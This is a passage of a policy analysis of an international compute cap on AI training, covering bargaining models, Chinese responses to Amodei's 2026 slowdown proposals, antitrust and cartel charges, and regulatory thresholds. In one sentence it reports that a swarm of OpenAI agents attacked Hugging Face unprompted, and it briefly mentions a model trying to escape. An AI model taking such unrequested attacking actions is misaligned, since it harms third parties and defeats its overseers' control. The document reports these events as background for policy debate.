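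If control stays at 4 but the risk of catastrophe in a race falls from 40% to 15%, with the same 15% risk when only one side advances, the follower's payoff is 1.75 from racing and still 1.78 from the unequal cap. The follower then gains only 0.03 by accepting the cap, which leaves nothing for monitoring. An equal split raises the gain to 0.75, but the agreement still fails because that supports only 0.028 findings a month and deterrence requires 0.068.

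Gan finds something similar when he replaces the chosen risks with those from his own simulations. If unrestrained development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the pause remains worthwhile for only the first few days at his baseline monitoring cost. If the chance is 75%, a race is so dangerous that for the first six months the leader would rather let a follower cheat than respond. As safety research makes a race more survivable, the threat to resume racing becomes more believable, and the agreement can hold from about month 6 to month 10. This kind of agreement seems to require a race dangerous enough that both sides want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that nobody would restart it if the other side cheated.

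When the racing risk is 15% and the value of control is also lowered, the follower under the unequal cap complies unprompted only if that value is below about 1.1. This means the power that comes from leading in AI must be worth hardly more than everything else the country would lose in a catastrophe. A ministry that sees AI mainly as office software might value control that little, but a military general staff is unlikely to.

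The kind of plateau therefore matters. If pretraining plateaued but reinforcement learning and automated research kept advancing, the race could stay dangerous and worth winning, and Gan's original numbers would fit better. If progress stopped everywhere, both the danger and the value of winning would shrink, and a follower might reasonably question the need for a cap.

A plateau could also bring the two sides closer together, which makes cheating harder to police. Gan considers rivals with equal capability, where a secret programme puts the cheat ahead at once. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement works under his assumptions. If it takes twelve months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes eighteen, until month 22.8. Flat returns help because a cheat would need longer to build a decisive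 lead.

### Bargaining over a lasting agreement

Even when a cap would leave both sides better off, they have to agree on which one. Suppose a race would give the follower 0.35 and the leader 0.65. At the start of the pause, any cap that gives the follower between about 0.37 and 0.5 passes Gan's test for both. The follower wants 0.5, the leader wants to concede no more than 0.37, and the model doesn't determine where they would settle. The range can also disappear if both sides are optimistic. If the follower expects 0.6 from a race and the leader expects 0.8, no division satisfies both.

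Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that this is the usual situation. He points out that states have to choose among many possible agreements, which they rank differently, before they face the problem of stopping cheating. Political scientists had tended to focus on cheating, treating arms control as a repeated prisoners' dilemma. A state that expects to deal with its rival for decades has more to lose by cheating, which is why the usual advice is to make states care about the future. But a state that expects an agreement to last for decades also has more to gain by holding out for better terms.

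His model of the bargaining stage is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose there are two possible deals, which give the follower 0.3 or 0.5 of a benefit worth 1 a year, and that each year without a deal costs each side 0.1. In Fearon's equilibrium with delay, the leader gives in at a yearly rate of

r × (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 2r

where r is the rate at which the parties discount the future, including the chance that the agreement will lapse. The follower gives in at a rate of 3r. If r is 20%, the standoff lasts a year on average. If r is 5%, because both sides expect the deal to hold, it lasts four years. The deals and costs in this example are invented, but the pattern is Fearon's. The more durable the agreement, the longer it can take to get one.

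A long standoff is especially awkward on Gan's timeline, because compute keeps growing while the parties negotiate. Gan also expects that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. Both effects are probably real. A short, renewable agreement would give the parties less reason to fight over every clause, and a follower would be less afraid of permanently giving up its position.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union found the arms race expensive and expected to face each other for a long time, yet neither moved quickly to end it. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, and that America's military potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". A leader that believes its rival is about to run out of chips can reason the same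 way. By the time the two powers negotiated seriously over missiles, around 1970, satellites had already solved much of the monitoring problem. The main obstacles were which weapons to count and what relative levels to allow.

If Fearon is right, short-lived governments may find it easier to settle. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to arms control agreements between adversaries. Smaller countries have less room to hold out in any case. Fearon notes that in talks among many states, a state the others don't need risks being left out of the deal.

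### Relative gains

A follower might also reject a cap that benefits it if the leader would benefit more. International relations scholars call this the relative-gains problem. Under the unequal cap above, the follower gains 0.78 and the leader gains 2.22. A government could worry more about that difference than about its own gain.

According to Fearon, this worry is rational only if two conditions hold. The state that gains more must be unable to promise that it won't use its new strength to demand further concessions, and the parties must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance. The first condition fits AI well, because an American president can't bind a successor not to exploit a lead. The threat to retaliate, which sustains most cooperation between rivals, also loses its force if the lead leaves the follower too weak to carry it out.

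Patience makes this worse. The political scientist Tingley shows that when a state expects to lose bargaining strength, the more it values the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful conflict now. A far-sighted follower might therefore refuse a cap that a short-sighted one would sign. The second condition is easier to meet, because a cap can take many forms. A uniform ceiling, or a ratio cap that narrows on a timetable, could keep the balance close to what it would otherwise have been.

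The problem should also be smaller when more countries join. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* finds that concern over relative gains seriously impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less with more than two. An agreement between only Washington and Beijing would be the most exposed to this problem, although it would be easier to negotiate and inspect than one with thirty members.

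Followers have historical grounds for suspicion. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements that states seek for disarmament, for stability and for advantage, and shows that governments often pursue several of these aims together. The Nixon administration did so when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. An American proposal for a compute cap could also be both a sincere attempt to avoid catastrophe and an attempt to lock in a lead. Evidence of the second motive wouldn't disprove the first, but it would give the follower reason to examine its share closely.

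Inspections can also change whether a follower gains by accepting a cap. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that most arms control fails because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Gan's cost of 27 covers only the resources spent on monitoring, not this danger. If China fully declared its chips, it could reveal how many were smuggled and where they are, which American export-control officials want to know. If the agreement then broke down, China would face tighter controls than before it signed.

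Plan A's open research would expose the leader in a similar way. The AI Futures Project would have both countries publish all their AI research, which would make cheating easier to spot. It would also give followers the methods they now have to copy or rediscover, which is a real concession to them. But a follower that cheated would then catch up sooner, leaving inspectors less time to notice.

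## How China has answered American calls for a slowdown

No one has yet asked China to accept or reject a compute cap. The closest test came in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars replied. His proposals included no FLOP limit, and Anthropic couldn't commit the US government to anything. But the replies give some idea of which terms China objects to and which it might accept.

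### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since roughly the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thought that even another year or two of research on controlling such systems could greatly reduce the danger.

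He wanted training to continue, but with every frontier company giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments removing the legal obstacles. Finally, he wanted the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

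The plan also limited how far the democracies could slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's argument that they can slow only by as much as their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because the Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more. If the lead is six months and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese ones carry on as before, the lead is gone after a year, and the Americans then have to speed up or fall behind.

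Amodei wanted Washington to protect that lead. He asked it not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists two more measures, stronger protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also briefly raised the idea of a worldwide pause but thought governments were unlikely to agree to one.

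A lead of about six months is too short to allow an extra year or two of safety research. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had already argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which would be long enough, if they closed the gaps in export controls and stopped distillation. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that stopping distillation alone would roughly double China's present lag, bringing it to the bottom of that range. To a Chinese reader, then, much of the extra time for safety would come from holding Chinese laboratories back.

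On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still favored both coordination with China on safety and firm export controls.

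The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic would start with only 14 days, although it had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how long each generation of models takes. If a developer needed 120 days to build a model with the help of the previous one, it would build about three generations a year. A 60- to 90-day wait would cut that to about two, while a 14-day wait would cut it only to 2.7. The 120-day figure is invented, and the real effect would probably be smaller because the developer could keep working with its older model during the wait.

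Such a rule need not favour the leader. It limits how soon a developer may build on its own results, however many chips it has, so a follower that obeyed the same rule would not fall further behind because of it. If the rule existed only in American law, a Chinese follower might even gain. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Anthropic's Claude in China. Unless Anthropic also delayed a model's release, a Chinese laboratory could use the model for research while the rule still required Anthropic to wait.

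### Officials, state newspapers and scholars

The first Chinese replies came on Monday 14 September, two days after the first essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a briefing that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Guo also called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development together. His appeal is general enough to fit almost any later policy, including a cap.

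The commerce ministry was blunter. Stan reports that it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and remarks that it treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, gave a reason for reading the essay that way. Once people describe AI as the technology that will determine national security and the future of civilisation, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

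State newspapers went further than the foreign ministry. China Daily accused Amodei and two backers of the essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, of a coordinated attempt to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". But the same editorial said the two countries should "cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed their planned talks. The Global Times, a more combative state paper, described a "silent AI Cold War" meant to curb China's AI and exclude China from governing the technology. Its editorial, which Mint quotes, also warned that leaving China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

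The Global Times then published the views of individual experts, nearly all of them hostile. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought talk of runaway AI gave companies an excuse for huge investments that hadn't yet put them far enough ahead. A state newspaper selected these private opinions, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think.

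A forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is a better sample. The South China Morning Post covered it in early December, and Kanchwala (2026) relays that coverage in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Despite what the headline suggests, none of the three main speakers announced government policy there, though one has a formal role in advising the state.

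Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't curb progress because of any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with an interest in the outcome. He compared AI to civil aviation, where innovation continues under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

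Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, who moderated the session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. His warning is one of the better arguments for a slowdown, since a developer that can't predict dangerous behaviour needs time to look for it, but it isn't an endorsement of one.

### Objections that an even-handed cap would remove

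Nobody proposed a uniform cap, so these replies don't show that China would refuse one. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would slow down only as much as their lead allowed, while Washington denied China the means of closing it. A Chinese official could reject that plan and still accept a uniform cap, which would leave Chinese developers room to catch up.

Much of the Chinese anger was about chips, distillation and the American wish to stay ahead. A uniform compute cap combined with ordinary chip sales would remove most of those grievances. The complaint about who was invited is about who writes the rules. An equal role in the negotiations, like the one China gets in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would answer it.

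Gao's objection is harder to meet because he wants to restrain only particular kinds of system, while a ceiling on training runs restrains progress in general, however fairly it treats the parties. Gong's preference for evidence and market forces is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. So the calmest critics might be the least satisfied by an even-handed cap. Both might find a rule about self-improving systems easier to accept, and Amodei's waiting period is much closer to such a rule than a compute cap is.

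Another objection could become stronger during a scaling plateau. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Amodei made his proposal while AI was speeding up, and gave the acceleration as a reason. A leader that proposed a cap after its own progress had flattened would look much more like Ma's description, even if its fears were sincere. A plateau might therefore make a follower more suspicious of the offer, even though the follower would lose less by signing.

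Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down", which now looks too strong. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and held back one frontier model from full internal use, and Kanchwala reports that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal development at a real competitive disadvantage. These are the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic was still improving its models quickly in November, but they are evidence against the idea that the whole proposal was a pretence.

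By late November, however, China had felt the restrictive part of Amodei's programme more than the cooperative part. No law required any American company to slow down, but American chips had become harder to get, and Anthropic and OpenAI had started hiding their models' full reasoning from users, which makes distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, according to ChinaTalk, although the company expects distillers to find ways around them.

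Chinese suspicion of limits on compute also has an older source. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay that strongly opposes American policy, traces the idea of controlling AI through hardware to researchers who worried about misuse by anyone. It argues that this concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022 and led to sweeping American export controls in October 2022. The essay also recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Whether or not this account is fair to the people in it, China has mainly experienced limits on compute as restrictions placed on China.

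Amodei's language probably didn't help either. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that a government is unlikely to negotiate with people who have just called it a grave danger. He would keep, or at least doesn't dispute, the export controls, but he would base the case for talks on what both sides stand to lose.

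A hostile first answer is weak evidence that a government will refuse a deal. A government that expected to bargain would have good reason to call the opening offer unfair, even if it meant to agree later.

### The American fear of losing the lead

Beijing saw the slowdown as a plan to keep America ahead, and American politicians opposed it for nearly the opposite reason. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Mint reports that he also told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the danger was a "hoax" and that critics were playing into the hands of people who might include China.

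House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium would lose the United States its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the laboratories accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Qi cites Reuters for both statements. Amodei's position is close to Bessent's, and he cites Bessent in agreeing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He differs from Trump and Johnson mainly in thinking that America can give up some of its lead for safety.

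Some of the disagreement is about the size of the American lead that a slowdown could use up. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". According to ChinaTalk, the usual estimates may be about two months too low, because they are based on release dates and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

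Sacks's reasoning also assumes that China would keep its pace if America slowed. ChinaTalk tests this with two kinds of American rule. The first restricts what laboratories may use, such as compute or AI systems that do research. If a lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving American compute would remove a quarter of the lead that a sixteenfold advantage provides. The Institute for Progress puts that lead at about 13 months without distillation, so America would lose a little over three months. That is a large part of a lead of six or seven months, but losing it wouldn't put China in front.

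Under the second kind of rule, laboratories keep building but test their models for longer before releasing them. That gives Chinese developers less to copy, so the real gap might even widen. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own laboratories without an agreement with China and still stay ahead, although a long enough slowdown could eliminate the lead.

The American and Chinese fears therefore fit different designs, and neither fits all of them.

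| Arrangement | Fear that America loses its lead | Fear that China stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Only American developers accept a limit | Justified if the limit is strict or lasts long | Mostly unjustified |
| Uniform ceiling at the frontier | Justified for the size of training runs | Justified for chips if export controls stay |
| Standstill for everyone | Mostly unjustified | Justified |
| Amodei's September plan | Justified if the real lead is smaller than the estimates | Justified |

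Both sides have reason to object to the uniform ceiling. Washington could ease China's objection by selling it more chips, but that would strengthen the American objection.

Anthropic argues that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead, and that such a lead would help democracies get favourable terms. Gan's model gives this some support, since a follower that expects to do badly in a race will settle for a smaller share under a cap. Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI, before the advantage became permanent. Gan's model can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because the follower in it can only pause or advance.

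### China's safety framework and the talks with Washington

China released an updated AI safety framework on the same Monday that China Daily attacked the slowdown. The Standardisation Administration of China wrote it under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. According to The Straits Times, the framework describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" in AI and says the technology's speed and direction may exceed human control, a possibility that "demands attention and vigilance". It also warns that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale.

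These are close to the two concerns that led Amodei to propose a slowdown. Chinese regulators evidently don't regard them as an American invention, whatever the state newspapers say about his motives. But calling for vigilance is much less than agreeing to train smaller models, and Mint notes that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not advocated slowing down for safety. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. President Xi has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI.

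Direct talks have produced two agreements so far, neither of which limits compute. After Xi and Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the notification mechanism in his November essay.

By early December it was unclear whether either mechanism was working. According to Kanchwala, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips the same month, possibly by coincidence. The speakers in Hong Kong still thought the two mechanisms were the best opening for cooperation. Gong wanted the governments to begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report to the other.

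## Smaller firms, open-weight developers and the charge of a cartel

Like Chinese state newspapers, some American officials and commentators suspected that the companies calling for a slowdown wanted to protect their lead. They accused the companies of trying to form a cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less, or to compete less hard, so that all of them earn more. They counted smaller developers among the victims. A compute cap could work like a cartel, but the leaders' customers would then lose the most, and small developers might even gain. The cost of complying with rules is a bigger threat to small firms.

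### How a limit on development can raise profits

Much of what rivals spend in a race only cancels out what the others spend. Suppose two leaders each earn $10 billion a year, and a better model costs $6 billion to develop (the figures are invented). If only one develops it, that company takes $8 billion of business from its rival and ends up with $12 billion, while the rival has $2 billion. If both develop one, neither gains customers and each keeps $4 billion. Each company does better by developing the model whatever the other does, so both spend the money, although an agreement not to would leave each with $10 billion.

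A cap on training runs could serve as that agreement. The leaders would avoid the most expensive runs, and their existing products would sell for longer and at higher prices because nothing better would replace them. Customers would wait longer for improvements. The example exaggerates the savings, since better models also bring in new customers and a capped leader would still spend heavily on experiments.

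A firm outside a cartel usually benefits from it, because it can sell at the higher prices without limiting its own output. Under a uniform ceiling, followers could also keep scaling up, and the leaders would find it harder to keep prices high as followers caught up. If a follower published its weights, any cloud company could offer the model for little more than the cost of running it. Leaders that wanted to keep profiting from their existing products would therefore have to stop followers from catching up, either with a standstill or with rules that followers can't afford to comply with.

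### Fixed costs and the firm far below the cap

Audits, security measures and reports can protect leaders even if nobody slows down, because much of their cost doesn't depend on a developer's size. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.25% of it, while one with $200 million spends 25%. When a company seeks rules that burden its competitors more than itself, economists call this "raising rivals' costs".

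The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece from October, makes this charge against Anthropic, arguing that only rich, established firms could meet the burdens Amodei wants. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, as much as the entire revenue of the smaller company in the example. A firm with fewer and weaker models would presumably pay much less for evaluation, but probably not a hundred times less.

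A compute cap by itself does little of this to a firm far below it. A start-up that trains at 10²³ FLOP and triples its compute each year would take more than eight years to reach a cap of 10²⁷. Until then, it would bear compliance costs only if regulators set the reporting threshold low enough to cover its runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 10²² FLOP, so the start-up would need the inspectors' approval. If the threshold were 10²⁶, it would have nothing to file. The start-up might still learn less from leaders that had slowed down, as Chinese laboratories might.

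### The request for an antitrust waiver

Amodei himself wrote in his September essay that some coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. He named no compute figure, but Holland & Knight, an American law firm, lists the amount of training compute among the things he thought companies might agree to limit.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered the next day. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He argued that they already had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also accused them of wanting evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

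A waiver would not give them that power, because a private agreement can't bind a start-up that hasn't signed it. It would only let the leaders restrain themselves together. Sending evaluators into other companies would take regulation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, objected to both requests. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he said on 15 September that the companies were "asking for barriers to entry", and that this "sure sounds like moat digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity in asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The barriers to entry he described would come from the regulation, and the risk of a cartel from the exemption.

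The companies didn't make one clear request. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI didn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google. Yet Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Criticism also came from opponents of the Trump administration. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

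Nvidia publishes open-weight models but earns most of its money from chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw little need for new rules, saying market forces would be enough to make companies innovate safely. The American Conservative, arguing on behalf of open-weight developers, suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give both companies a motive to burden them.

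### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

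The plaintiffs are customers, not small developers, and their case rests on the loss of better products. A court could rule for them without deciding whether the slowdown would have excluded anyone from the market.

The plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including the request for a waiver. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day he published it, but praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to train less.

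The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement could help their case, because courts look for behaviour that makes little sense for a company acting alone. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling that revived a price-fixing suit against casino hotels partly on such grounds. But the statement also asked the government to support a global slowdown, and American law generally protects such appeals.

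Sacks said that slowing down was good business for OpenAI and Anthropic, since a dangerous product exposes them to lawsuits and customers want reliable models. This argument would help the companies he was attacking, because if he was right, each had its own reason to slow down and needed no agreement.

The subscribers must then show that they lost something. A federal judge recently dismissed claims that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers who sued offered no evidence that search would have been better without the deals. The AI subscribers may find this easier, since their providers have spoken openly about delaying stronger models. Legal 500's update of 8 November reports no ruling in their case.

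### Whether safety can justify an agreement

The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn bare agreements to restrict output without first examining the agreements' effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harm to it. Holland & Knight think this classification would decide whether a court upheld a slowdown agreement, and that a safety argument would probably not save one the court regarded as a bare restriction.

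Defenders of coordination rely on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets competitors accept a restriction if it supports a legitimate joint project. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports David Lawrence's view that the doctrine protects efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Two other specialists, Bergmayer and Alford, disagree.

The wording of the agreement could matter a great deal. Suppose the companies run a joint programme to test models for dangerous behaviour, and agree not to train anything larger than the programme can test. That limit supports a joint project, whereas a bare promise to stay below 10²⁷ FLOP supports only the slowdown itself. A private compute cap may therefore be one of the hardest kinds of safety agreement to defend. Holland & Knight think a court would see a promise to slow down collectively very differently from joint safety research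 that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

The precedents aren't encouraging. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Loupia also cites the European Commission's 2021 finding that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. So an agreement to limit technical progress can count as a cartel even if nobody fixes a price. But the carmakers' agreement left the public less protected, while a compute cap would aim to protect it more.

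The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts and found almost no support for a statutory exemption from antitrust law. Most thought existing law could handle genuine safety work, and many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters telling companies in advance whether the government would challenge a plan. One feared that even weighing safety against lost competition would encourage agencies to excuse other restraints for whatever social goal was in fashion. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe.

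Regulation would avoid the antitrust problem because the Sherman Act restricts private agreements, not limits that Congress imposes. By early December, Congress had passed neither a compute cap nor an antitrust exemption. The exemption closest to passing came from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, whose bill covers only information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The bill would let a company warn a rival that a model had tried to escape, but it would not let the two agree on how large a model to train. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured the exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether it is still there.

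The strictest pending proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would pause advanced AI development until the government creates a safety agency. The bill's sponsors are on the left, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump opposes such restrictions.

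### Size thresholds

Lawmakers can reduce the burden of fixed costs by exempting small developers. Anthropic proposed such an exemption in a regulatory framework it published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would have to publish risk reports every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

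The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets a higher compute threshold. It covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would add audits for recursive self-improvement.

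The table shows why Anthropic's financial tests matter. It is based on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed and renting for an illustrative price of $2 an hour.

| Training run | H100-hours | Cost of the run | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $14 million | applies if revenue or research spending is high enough | exempt |
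| Just above 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | applies if revenue or research spending is high enough | applies |
| Just above 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | $1.4 billion | applies, if training counts as research spending | applies |

Many start-ups could raise the $14 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so that threshold alone would be a poor test of a firm's size. The financial tests keep such a firm exempt until it is much richer. It would then face all the duties at once, which might discourage a company with $490 million in revenue from growing, though probably not for long.

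Thresholds can also exempt developers whose models are close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4, but Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was below both thresholds. Anthropic proposes to review its criteria at least once a year and eventually to replace raw compute with measures of capability. If regulators switched to capability measures, a small firm with an unusually good method could lose its exemption because its model was so capable.

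A cap can't exempt small firms in the same way. If a start-up with little revenue may train above the cap, the cap no longer prevents dangerous models, and a leading firm could get around it by funding the start-up. Lawmakers can exempt small firms from the paperwork, but the cap itself has to apply to everyone.

For open-weight developers, a cap might still be easier to comply with than some other rules. Anthropic wants an agency that can withdraw dangerous models from use, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require the developers it covers to be able to shut their systems down. No developer can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A training cap applies before a developer decides whether to release the weights, so it applies equally to open and closed models.

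### Small developers during a plateau

Flat returns make it harder to argue that a cap shuts small firms out. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, a firm that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP would have a model that gets a single step right about 87% of the time, compared with about 93% for a model at a ceiling of 10²⁷. Customers who check each step could switch to the small firm's model if the leaders raised their prices. Customers who want to delegate long jobs would have less choice, because by Fogelson and colleagues' method the model at the ceiling can complete tasks about twice as long. With the flatter curve in Lu's illustration, the tasks would be only about 1.3 times as long.

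But a cap at the frontier takes away the small firm's chance to overtake the leaders by training a larger model than theirs. OpenAI was much smaller than Google when it trained GPT-3 in 2020, and the model's size helped it get ahead. If a start-up has a 5% chance of using a record-breaking run to build a $100 billion business, that chance is worth $5 billion to its investors, which could be more than the rest of the company is worth. Under the cap, the start-up would have to compete through better methods, lower prices or a speciality.

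During a real plateau, the chance to attempt a record-breaking training run would be worth much less, since the resulting model would be hardly better than its rivals. The cap would hurt a challenger most if returns rose again while it was in force. A small firm that expects the plateau to end therefore has reason to oppose the cap, even if it has no plans to train anything near the limit.

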